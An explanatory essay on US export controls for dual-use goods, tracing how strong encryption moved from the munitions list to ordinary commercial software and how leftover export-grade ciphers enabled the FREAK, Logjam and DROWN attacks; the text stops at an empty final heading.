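# What happened when dual-use technologies under munitions controls became commodities

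## What does it mean to control a commercial product as a munition?

Export control laws require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply them most strictly to weapons, but also to dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses and are a much larger group that is harder to regulate. For years the United States required licences to export strong encryption and fast computers, and it licensed the companies that photographed the Earth in detail from orbit. Private individuals can now buy encryption, computing power and satellite pictures. Since 2022 the US government has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and it later extended controls to AI models.

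The United States licenses exports through two systems, with the State Department responsible for arms and the Commerce Department for dual-use goods. Popular accounts tend to describe all of these technologies as ones that Washington once treated as weapons, but this is true of only some of them. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) traces both systems to the years just after the Second World War, when the United States had a little more than half of the world's economy and still had its wartime machinery of rationing, censorship and economic warfare. Sellers face different requirements under each system, and for a mass-market product the difference can determine whether it has an export business at all.

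### The munitions list

The munitions list names the "defence articles" whose export the State Department licenses. Under the arms-export section of the U.S. Code, the President decides what goes on it. The section does not limit the list to explosives, and Diffie and Landau point out that the list covers many items that are not dangerous at all. The detailed rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992), the main question was whether a product was "inherently military in character". Having civilian uses did not settle the question, and the buyer's purpose was irrelevant. The wording has since changed, and an item can now qualify if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy on designating or determining defense articles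 and services*, the intended use is still not, by itself, a factor, so a listed product is a munition whether a law firm or an army buys it.

An American company selling an office encryption box to a Belgian distributor in 1992 would have been exporting a munition, because the munitions list named cryptographic equipment, with exceptions for such things as cash machines and copy protection. *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes what exporting a munition involves today. The company must first register with the State Department and pay an annual fee. It then applies for a licence, naming every consignee and freight forwarder. State Department bureaus consider whether the sale fits American foreign policy, and officials may check the buyer and ask the Pentagon's technology-security office for its view of the risk. For sales that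 meet certain criteria, Congress must be notified before a licence can be issued. The department can approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it for correction, or deny it. A licence lasts four years, or until the company has shipped the authorised amount. Embassy staff may later visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be.

These controls suit fighter aircraft, which have few buyers, nearly all of them governments. The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of private arms sales under them in fiscal year 2025. But they can make a commercial product nearly impossible to sell abroad. Diffie and Landau explain that approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allows for buying even a major system. They add that manufacturers often sell through layers of resellers, who may not know the final buyers or may not want to share their names.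 A Belgian distributor buying stock for its shelves, for example, cannot say who its customers will be.

When deciding whether to refuse an export, officials must weigh whether it would feed an arms race, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism, make conflict more likely, or damage arms-control agreements. They do not have to ask whether the Belgian customers could buy an equivalent box from a Swiss firm the next day. According to Diffie and Landau, an export that officials judge militarily imprudent is ruled out, however little the refusal will achieve. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Policies and Processes*, the State Department does take other nations' controls into account when it considers adding a new kind of item through the list's miscellaneous category, but this gives an exporter no argument once the item is listed. The same rules exclude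 licensing from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, so an exporter can expect little help from a court. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

### The Commerce list

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) address a different problem, which is that armies also need ordinary goods such as vehicles, clothing and copying machines. Diffie and Landau observe that if a government blocked every sale that could be useful to an unfriendly army, little international trade would remain. Their example is the Boeing 707, which had military versions that served as transports, tankers and intelligence aircraft. Officials knew that a foreign buyer might convert the airliner, but they still allowed exports, taking into account how the aircraft was configured and who the customer was.

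The Commerce Department's export rules are run by its Bureau of Industry and Security. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover all items in the United States and all American-made items anywhere, apart from those under another agency's exclusive control. They also cover some foreign products, including many in which controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of the value. But a covered item does not necessarily need a licence. The Commerce list names particular categories, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the category, the destination, the user and the use. Even an unlisted product can need one. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that controls may apply to unlisted software bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

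If the box were an ordinary Commerce item, the company would find its category on the list and look up Belgium. If that category needed no licence for Belgium, the company could ship a pallet to the distributor without knowing who the final customers were. If the order came from a restricted country, the company would apply for a licence, and if the government refused on national-security grounds, it could argue that the refusal was pointless.

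That argument has a legal name, foreign availability, and a procedure of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* has four parts, and a product must meet them all:

- The country in question can actually get the item.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs.
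- The quality is comparable, in function, performance and service life among other things.

A company can submit foreign catalogues, trade articles or photographs as evidence that a product is available abroad, and the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds that it is, the government drops the national-security control or grants the licence, unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must actively negotiate with the supplier countries to close off the alternative source.

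The foreign availability procedure applies only to controls that rest on national security, so a control that rests on foreign policy can survive a finding of foreign availability. It also excludes encryption products that moved from the munitions list in 1996, so the box would never have had the ordinary treatment sketched above. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) shows that the export law of 1949 did not require an inquiry into foreign availability and that Congress introduced one in 1969. The procedure was still in the regulations in June 2026, but its legal basis has weakened because a 2018 statute repealed most of the 1979 Act that it cites as its authority. The U.S. Code now has a softer statement of policy, that one-country controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, which reads more like advice to officials than a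 test an exporter could use to defeat a control.

### How an item changes lists

A company that does not know which system its product belongs to can ask the State Department to rule on that product through a process called commodity jurisdiction. The department consults the Defense and Commerce departments and considers the product's form, function, performance and design history. The company can appeal the ruling.

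Moving a whole class of products off the munitions list takes a political decision. The President must review the list periodically and give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item, describing any controls that will replace the old ones. Most encryption moved to the Commerce Department's control in 1996.

Encryption was legally a munition, but commercial supercomputers were not. The 1992 munitions list covered computers designed or modified for military use and left the rest to Commerce. Imaging satellites were munitions as hardware, but a separate law, the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, required a Commerce licence to operate them and sell their images. Communications satellites have been on both the munitions list and the Commerce list. AI chips fall under Commerce, and so do AI models, including in the order of June 2026.

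An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run or alter the model. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce the weights, and for the largest models it requires great quantities of specialised chips. Weights do not fit well into older control lists. SIPRI explains that they might count as "software" or "technology", but both categories usually depend on a link to a specific controlled item, which a general-purpose model may not have.

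### Knowledge, and what is already public

Both systems control know-how as well as goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. An engineer in California who explains a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian colleague has, in law, exported it to India. Commerce considers the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the arms rules, every country where the person has ever held citizenship counts, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a university compliance guide. For an Iranian who became a Canadian citizen, Commerce would therefore consider only Canada, while the arms rules would cover both countries.

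Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* applies this to AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals. If one of them gets controlled technical information from an unreleased model, that may be a deemed export, even if nobody intended it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the Commerce rules once someone has made it available to the public with no limits on passing it on, for example through libraries, open conferences or public websites. This exclusion exists partly because licensing cannot withdraw what anyone can already read, and partly to protect research and public debate. The arms regulations have a similar but narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain", which in 1992 covered material available through newsstands, bookshops, subscriptions, certain kinds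 of post, and libraries.

Commerce keeps two exceptions. One covers computer files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make certain firearms. The other covers encryption software, which is exempt from the rules only if it meets further conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is therefore exempt from the Commerce rules, but the same code on a disk is not unless it meets those conditions.

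### Coordination among allies

Blocking a sale from the United States achieves little if a Japanese or German company will make it instead. According to Casey, governments coordinate export controls because the controls work better when other suppliers observe them too, and because a country's own exporters then do not lose business to rivals under looser rules.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls mainly through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. In January 1950 the United States, Britain, France and six other European countries agreed on common lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Most of NATO eventually joined, along with Japan and Australia. The arrangement was informal, and the US government did not admit it existed until 1953. Diffie and Landau note that many products could move even between members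 only after a burdensome approval process.

The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states. They agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each government applies the lists through its own law. Unlike CoCom, Wassenaar names no adversary. Compliance is voluntary, and Russia is a member. Changes to the lists need consensus, and SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several additions and that a growing number of states, along with the European Union, have adopted their own controls. Wassenaar still updated its lists in 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025), but it is a weak substitute for a group of allies for controlling new technologies.

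### When a product is a commodity

A commodity here is a product sold in volume through ordinary channels to buyers the maker does not know. No export rule uses this definition, but four signs make a commodity fairly easy to recognise. Several independent companies make the product or a close substitute. The price is low enough that a small business can buy it without much thought. Many units are already in use, so a new control cannot reach them. And a stranger can buy it from a shop or a website. The last sign already has some legal weight, because control regimes generally exempt software on unrestricted retail sale, according to SIPRI.

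These signs are matters of degree, and a product can show some without the others. Airlines all over the world flew the Boeing 707, but it was expensive and Boeing knew its customers, so a licensing office could keep track of who had one.

Being a commodity is also different from having foreign availability. If every supplier of a cheap, popular product is in a country that enforces the same control, the product is a commodity at home but still hard to get in Moscow. A single foreign state firm, on the other hand, might supply an unfriendly army with something that has never been sold in shops.

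The encryption box would show all four signs once several companies made it and computer shops carried it. An applicant for a munitions licence would still have to name the customer.

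## How did strong encryption move from the munitions list to ordinary software?

For about thirty years after the Second World War, encryption's legal status as a munition made little difference to most businesses. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and nearly everyone who wanted machines for this worked for a government. Diffie and Landau explain that the few companies making cipher equipment sold mostly to governments, and that the United States licensed its wartime field cipher machine from a Swiss firm. Most of the American expertise was at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones.

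### DES and public-key cryptography

Two developments in the 1970s ended this near-monopoly, and the government sponsored one of them. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed a cipher designed by IBM for unclassified government data, and recommended it to companies too. The government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, but the standard's had only 56 bits, and because the NSA had recommended changes to the design, critics suspected it of weakening the cipher on purpose. The shorter key did weaken it considerably, but some of the other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened DES against a kind of attack that few people outside the agency knew about. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*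 (1996), a study requested by Congress, includes a history of encryption policy.

The other development, public-key cryptography, came from universities. It lets two people who have never met communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key by courier, and it now underlies the security of internet commerce. The NSA was unhappy that this research was public. One of its employees unofficially warned a professional society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. From 1980 the agency reviewed papers that authors voluntarily sent it before publication, and it asked for only a few changes.

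Diffie and Landau argue that officials soon saw they could not control research but could still control products through the export rules. An American company could legally sell strong encryption to American customers, but it needed a munitions licence to sell the same product in Belgium.

### The 40-bit limit

Before 1983 the State Department licensed every encryption export individually. Over the next few years officials exempted some products from this requirement, starting with ones that check a user's identity or detect tampering but do not hide a message. Products for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength. General software that kept messages secret was a harder case, and officials set a limit on its key length.

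A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If a cipher has no flaw to exploit, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has sixteen more bits, so the attacker's work grows by a factor of 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A longer key adds almost no work for the user, because strong ciphers take about as much work to build and run as weak ones.

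In 1992 officials agreed to let mass-market software out of the munitions system quickly if it used 40-bit keys and either RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security. Accounts differ on who made the deal. Diffie and Landau name the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA, while a list that the National Research Council took from the NSA describes an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. The Council's committee looked for an analysis justifying the 40-bit figure, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

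The compromise was awkward for both sides. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which was little protection for a company's product plans. But even weak encryption would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording and cannot sort them while they are encrypted.

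The 40-bit limit soon looked weaker. In 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, the machine could have tried all 1.1 trillion possible keys in 15 days, while finding a 56-bit key would have taken it up to 2,750 years.

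### Clipper and key escrow

Some officials hoped to avoid the argument over key length by allowing strong encryption that the government could unlock. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone security device that used DES, and officials worried that a mass market for such devices would defeat lawful wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip. Its classified 80-bit cipher, Skipjack, was about 17 million times harder to break by trial and error than DES. But under an arrangement known as key escrow, federal agencies would hold the parts of a key that could unlock each device's calls, and could give them to investigators with legal authority.

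The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it had received opposed the chip. AT&T put the chip in its device, but few others wanted it. A possible reason, given by the National Research Council, is that a company may well want a spare key to its stored files, in case an employee loses the original, but has little use for a spare key to a phone call. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold, 1999), which attacks the export controls, quotes an internal government memo describing police forces as reluctant to use escrowed radios because they cost more and could leave gaps in reception of up to ten seconds.

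Customers did not choose escrow for its own sake, so the administration offered easier exports as an incentive. In 1995 it proposed letting companies export software with 64-bit keys if an approved agent held a copy of the keys.

### The National Research Council's advice

The Council published its study in the summer of 1996. Its committee had sixteen members, thirteen of them with security clearances, and the chairman had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan. Many opponents of the government's policy expected the committee to back the administration, according to Diffie and Landau, but it did not.

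The committee thought that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It also thought that export controls had given intelligence agencies some extra time, so it recommended relaxing the controls progressively rather than abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easy to export, and it wanted officials to raise that threshold as computers improved. Stronger products would go quickly to a list of approved companies that promised to provide readable text in response to lawful requests, and these companies could hold their own keys. The committee also wanted vendors to give the government full technical details of what they exported, including source code if necessary. It opposed any law against using encryption inside the United States.

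The committee judged DES "good enough" for most purposes for about another decade, reasoning that only very well-funded organisations would be able to break it. This forecast proved wrong after two years.

### The transfer of 1996

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 and a memorandum moving most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list, effective 30 December. Exporters would have noticed much less change than this move from weapon to commercial product suggests. Much of the State Department's licensing staff for encryption moved to Commerce along with the work.

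*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single review, which might take only seven days. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they submitted a plan for building or selling products with "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea as escrow. The bureau checked progress against the plan every six months before renewing permission. Companies could export products with key recovery at any strength to all but seven countries, once the bureau had approved both the product and whoever would hold the keys. Almost everything else still needed a licence for every country except Canada.

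In several ways the new system was stricter than the ordinary Commerce rules:

- Commerce could license a product only if it passed both the national-security test and the foreign-policy test.
- Officials did not have to consider foreign availability. Clinton determined that exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the facts about foreign products could not go before the public or a judge without exposing classified information.
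- The usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts did not apply.
- The Justice Department, whose interest was in wiretaps, gained a part in reviewing licence applications.

The White House memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) also treated source code, the text that programmers write, as a product rather than as information. Putting it on an internet site that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the owner took precautions to keep them out. If Congress passed a new export law that did not allow adequate controls, encryption was to return to the munitions list where the law permitted. For federal rule-making purposes, the bureau described the transfer from the munitions list as keeping "a continuity of controls".

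A company could now export a DES box to a Belgian distributor without a munitions licence if it promised to work on a different kind of box, which the distributor had not requested.

### The end of the 56-bit limit

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a campaigning non-profit, built a machine to show that 56-bit keys were too short. It connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips, cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build. RSA's research laboratory had offered $10,000 to whoever could find a particular DES key, and the machine found it in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together, was 39 days. EFF opposed the government's policy and wanted to embarrass it, but the test was fair because RSA had set the puzzle. EFF (1999) reported that a worldwide team that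 included EFF cut the time to just under 23 hours in January 1999.

The table shows the time needed to try every key at the speed of the 1998 machine. An attacker would need half that time on average. In the contest, the machine found the right one after trying about a quarter of the keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Export limit agreed in 1992 |
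| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9.5 days | DES |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.6 years | Wassenaar limit for mass-market products, 1998 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 435,000 years | Clipper |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>20</sup> years | What customers wanted by the late 1990s |

In September 1998, before the two-year key-recovery programme had ended, the administration stopped requiring key recovery for exports of 56-bit products. It also allowed exports of encryption of any strength to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies in most countries, and to banks, insurers, health-care providers and online merchants in 42 countries. These changes took legal effect on 31 December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999). Diffie and Landau write that by then users around the world had come to expect 128-bit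 keys.

### The rule of January 2000

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Gore announced that key length would largely stop determining whether encryption could be exported. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into force on 14 January. After a one-time technical review, a company could export encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer outside the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The company could start shipping 30 days after the bureau received a complete application, unless the bureau objected.

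Companies could also export "retail" products to governments. The bureau classified a product as retail based on how widely and in what volume it sold, how it reached customers, whether users could modify it, and how much support the seller had to provide. These tests nearly describe a commodity. The category did not depend on encryption strength, so a 128-bit web browser could qualify, while a high-end router for a national telephone network could not.

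Publishers of open-source encryption, meaning code that anyone may read and reuse, only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code, and did not need to check who downloaded it. Under the rule, foreign employees of American computer companies also no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States, according to USIA (2000), the government's overseas information service.

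In October 2000, the administration loosened the rules further for exports to allies. Companies could ship nearly any encryption product to any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, as soon as they had notified the bureau. They no longer had to know who the final customers were.

The controls had become narrow but had not disappeared. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a policy that still required companies to submit most strong products for review. They also needed a licence to sell non-retail products to governments outside the favoured countries. Code-breaking tools needed a licence for export to any country, and embargoed countries stayed off limits. Encryption made for military use never left the munitions list, and the extra conditions on published encryption software still apply.

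By fiscal year 2000, officials had few encryption exports left to stop. The bureau processed 1,094 applications for encryption licences that year, 37 per cent fewer than the year before. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, and refused nine, worth about $3 million. It sent the rest back without a decision.

### Why did the government give way?

Critics of the controls mainly emphasized foreign competition, and they could cite counts of foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting them in 1993 and had found 656 in 29 countries by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the count at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries, with Britain and Germany making the most. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than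 DES.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that wanted the controls relaxed, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of its five authors worked for a company that sold security software. The researchers also focused on finding products that were not yet in the database, so some of the growth since the earlier count may come from better searching. The earlier count had a more basic weakness, since Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products and knew the others from brochures. When the National Research Council's committee read some of those brochures, it found products that accepted one-letter passwords. The committee did not think American stand-alone products were any better on average. But it pointed out that most customers wanted encryption built into general-purpose software, which very few foreign companies sold, and that American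 companies dominated that market.

The surveys establish that a determined buyer could get strong encryption without American help, but not that foreign products had already taken much of the market by 1999. Under the 1996 order, officials also had no legal obligation to act on such evidence. The administration knew in 1996 that there were hundreds of foreign products, and it kept the controls. The products mattered more because American companies feared losing business to them. A committee advising the Commerce Department, whose 1998 report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, described a German company called Brokat, which had entered the online banking business by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. In four years it grew from almost nothing to half of the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, and the committee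 worried that American companies would lose the rest of the business as well.

The computer industry lobbied so hard partly because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and as the web spread, ordinary business customers came to expect encryption. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley, which disliked the policy. They were not neutral observers, since Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in exports. But the dates fit their account.

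The timing fits a role for Congress even better. From 1996, some members introduced bills to limit the executive's power over encryption exports, the later ones under the name SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption). None had enough support to override the veto Clinton had promised. In 1999, however, a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was headed for a vote of the full House when Gore made the announcement. By changing the regulations itself, the administration gave companies much of what the bill offered and kept the power to change the rules again. The new rule also helped it in court, because it could now ask the judges to declare moot a free-speech case over source code that it had lost.

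Key escrow could work only if other countries required it too, since customers would otherwise buy foreign products without it. In December 1998 the administration seemed to have made progress. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who had been free to export mass-market software with keys of any length, agreed to a 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption. Reinhold cites a report that the United States had threatened Sweden with trade sanctions to get its agreement. But each government decided how to apply the limit, and several did not want to apply it strictly. France dropped its restrictions on domestic encryption of up to 128 bits, and British support for compulsory escrow faded. In June 1999 Germany declared its support for strong encryption both at home and for export.

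Suspicion of American motives made things worse. A report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that its purpose was industrial espionage. The European Union freed encryption trade among its members and close partners in June 2000, too late to explain Gore's announcement. That decision led to the changes the Clinton administration made in October, as it had promised to do if Europe moved first.

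Diffie and Landau also suggest that the intelligence agencies had stopped fighting as hard. Officials defended the controls in public by talking about drug dealers and terrorists, and their proposals came to suit police with court orders more than agencies that collect foreign communications in bulk. This is the view of outsiders, and the agencies did not explain themselves. But the January 2000 rule looks like one they could accept, since it still required licences for sales to the buyers and networks they most wanted to listen to.

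The bill in Congress probably decided the timing. Without it, the administration might have gone on raising the key-length limit a few bits at a time, as it had since 1992. But the bill would not have got so far without the industry's lobbying, which the foreign products and the growth of online business made much more persuasive. EFF's machine had also ruled out the one compromise, a 56-bit limit, which the National Research Council had recommended and the government had partly accepted.

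The new policy faced a test a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea several weeks later.

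## What did the encryption controls achieve, and what did they cost?

Officials had not expected to hold encryption back forever, so the controls had not necessarily failed when, by the end of 2000, almost anyone outside the embargoed countries could legally get strong American encryption. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies built, since a company had to show officials its encryption before exporting it. Intelligence chiefs already accepted that they would be able to read less over time. By that standard, the policy worked if strong encryption arrived noticeably later than it would have otherwise.

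The committee thought the controls had limited the use of encryption abroad, and called the effect "nontrivial". The controls clearly cut foreign sales of American products with encryption, few foreign rivals filled the gap, and more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. Foreign customers therefore mostly went without encryption. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that foreign encryption was at least as good as American encryption and that Americans had no monopoly on the mathematics. He was right about the mathematics, but most customers used whatever encryption came with the American software they had already chosen.

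The committee itself doubted how much the controls had achieved. Major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls could not affect some of the most important targets. Few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them, so the committee could not tell how much of the delay abroad came from the controls and how much from indifference. It guessed that both contributed. The 2005 version of Diffie and Landau's history gives some reason to put more weight on indifference. It describes the encrypted share of the world's communications as still minuscule, five years after the government relaxed the controls. Diffie and Landau blame technical difficulty and weak demand as well as politics, because encryption needs a large investment up front and does little good until nearly everyone has it.

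### The effect inside the United States

The government never seriously tried to get Congress to restrict encryption at home. Diffie and Landau argue that it did not need to, because the export rules had much of the same effect.

Their argument starts from the industry's reliance on foreign sales. A typical company had to design products that it could export, and it could not easily add strong encryption for Americans afterwards. Security is a supporting feature that people don't buy a computer system for, and encryption works properly only when designers build it into the other features from the start. Developing two complete versions was possible but expensive, and the two usually had to work with each other. A stronger domestic version also showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Companies would have accepted these drawbacks if enough Americans had demanded security, but few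 did, so Americans got the export version.

The last step is the most open to doubt, because it makes the controls only part of the cause. But *Encryption Technology*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress from the late 1990s, gives much the same account. According to the briefing, the administration could not limit domestic use of encryption, so it tried to influence that use through export rules, knowing that most companies did not want to make two versions of their products.

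The National Research Council's committee collected examples of how far the controls' effects reached. Kerberos used encryption mainly to check the identity of users on a network, a permitted use, but it could also hide messages, which the rules prohibited. Most of the sites that distributed Kerberos as source code removed all the encryption, including the part that checked identities. One company removed every security feature from a product because it expected trouble over exports, though some of those features would have qualified for an exemption. The State Department and the NSA claimed control even over products with no encryption if they had a "socket" where a user could plug some in.

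The controls also hurt American companies abroad. Intruders broke into one multinational's customer-support site in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the loss, but the rules made it hard to install strong encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but Diffie and Landau point out that companies had little reason to make that software secure enough for military use while export controls kept them from selling the secure version abroad.

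### Why 40-bit encryption still mattered to the NSA

Even ciphers that a French researcher could break in eight days worried an intelligence agency, because its interception equipment had to sort a large number of messages almost instantly. If only a few messages are encrypted, the agency can pick them out as interesting, record them all and break them later. If many are encrypted, it has to either record a great deal of worthless traffic, which fills its disks, or discard messages unread.

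The Electronic Frontier Foundation's code-breaking machine of 1998 would have needed about six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, so finding the keys to a million messages, each with a different key, would have taken it more than two months. The NSA could have built many such machines, but it would still have had to store every message before learning that most were of no interest. Diffie and Landau thought that 40-bit encryption on even a few per cent of the world's communications would have been a formidable barrier.

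If that is right, the NSA gained less from the exact limit on key length than from whatever discouraged companies from using encryption at all. The Kerberos sites, which removed encryption they were probably allowed to keep, would have helped the agency more than a company that exported a 40-bit product.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

The weak encryption that companies did ship outlasted the rules by more than fifteen years. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made an early web browser, designed a protocol called SSL to protect web connections. Its later versions are called TLS. A browser and a web server begin each connection by agreeing on a method of encryption that both support. To comply with the export rules, the protocol included "export-grade" options, with 40-bit keys for the messages and a 512-bit limit on the public keys that the two sides use to agree on a message key. (Public keys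 have to be much longer than message keys because mathematical shortcuts exist for breaking them.)

*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) traces the export encryption options into TLS 1.0, which the internet's standards body published in 1999, just before the government stopped restricting exports by key length. Many server operators left the options on so that old browsers would still work. They seemed harmless because no modern browser requested them.

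In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack ("Factoring RSA Export Keys"). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that a bug made several browsers accept an export-grade key they had not asked for. An attacker who controlled part of the network between the browser and the server could change the browser's opening message into a request for export-grade encryption. The server would answer with a 512-bit key, and the browser would use it. After factoring the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it, the attacker could read or alter the traffic.

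Factoring an export-grade key takes hours, longer than a browser will wait. Attackers could still succeed because servers generated a supposedly temporary key at startup and reused it for hours, days or even months, as Heninger and Halderman explain in *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* (2016). Researchers spent about $100 to break such a key on the NSA's own website, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

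Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet on the day of the announcement. Among web servers with certificates that browsers trust, 36.7 per cent accepted export-grade keys, as did 9.6 per cent of the million most popular sites. Within about a week, the share of trusted servers accepting them fell to 6.5 per cent, but the share of popular sites fell only to 8.5 per cent. The list of exposed sites on 10 March still included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan. That month the Australian state of New South Wales held an election in which the online voting system relied on an outside server that accepted the weak keys. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes how an attacker could have used FREAK to tamper with that server's traffic. According to Heninger and Halderman, about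 2 per cent of trusted sites still accepted export-grade keys in mid-2016.

Logjam followed in May 2015 and affected Diffie-Hellman, another common way to agree on a message key. The flaw was in TLS itself, not in the browsers. The server signs the numbers it sends but not its choice of method, so an attacker can request the export-grade method from the server and tell the browser that the server chose the full-strength one.

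Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites were open to the attack. Each server needs a large prime for Diffie-Hellman, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites used the same weak 512-bit prime, which programmers had written into many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about 70 seconds.

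The third attack, DROWN, affected even people whose own software was up to date. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) found that 17 per cent of web servers still supported SSLv2, a protocol version obsolete for about twenty years. The attacker records about a thousand modern connections, then sends altered copies of their key messages to an SSLv2 server that has the same private key. The server's replies use export-grade 40-bit encryption, which the attacker can break by trying every key, and each reply leaks a little about the original message. After about 40,000 probes, the attacker can read one recorded connection. The researchers did this in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing. Because organisations often use one private key for several machines, such as a website and a mail server, 33 per cent of web servers were vulnerable. By 2019, SSL Labs, a testing service,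 put the vulnerable share at 1.2 per cent.

The export rules were only part of the cause of these attacks. FREAK also needed careless programming, Logjam a design mistake, and DROWN operators who had never switched off an old protocol. Aviram and colleagues note that weak technology with no connection to export policy also survives for decades. But FREAK, Logjam and the main version of DROWN could not have worked without the weakened encryption options. DROWN's discoverers had no reason to believe that anyone had used it before they announced it, so they measured exposure to attack, and the known harm was mostly the work of repair.

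### Did the forecasts of lost sales come true?

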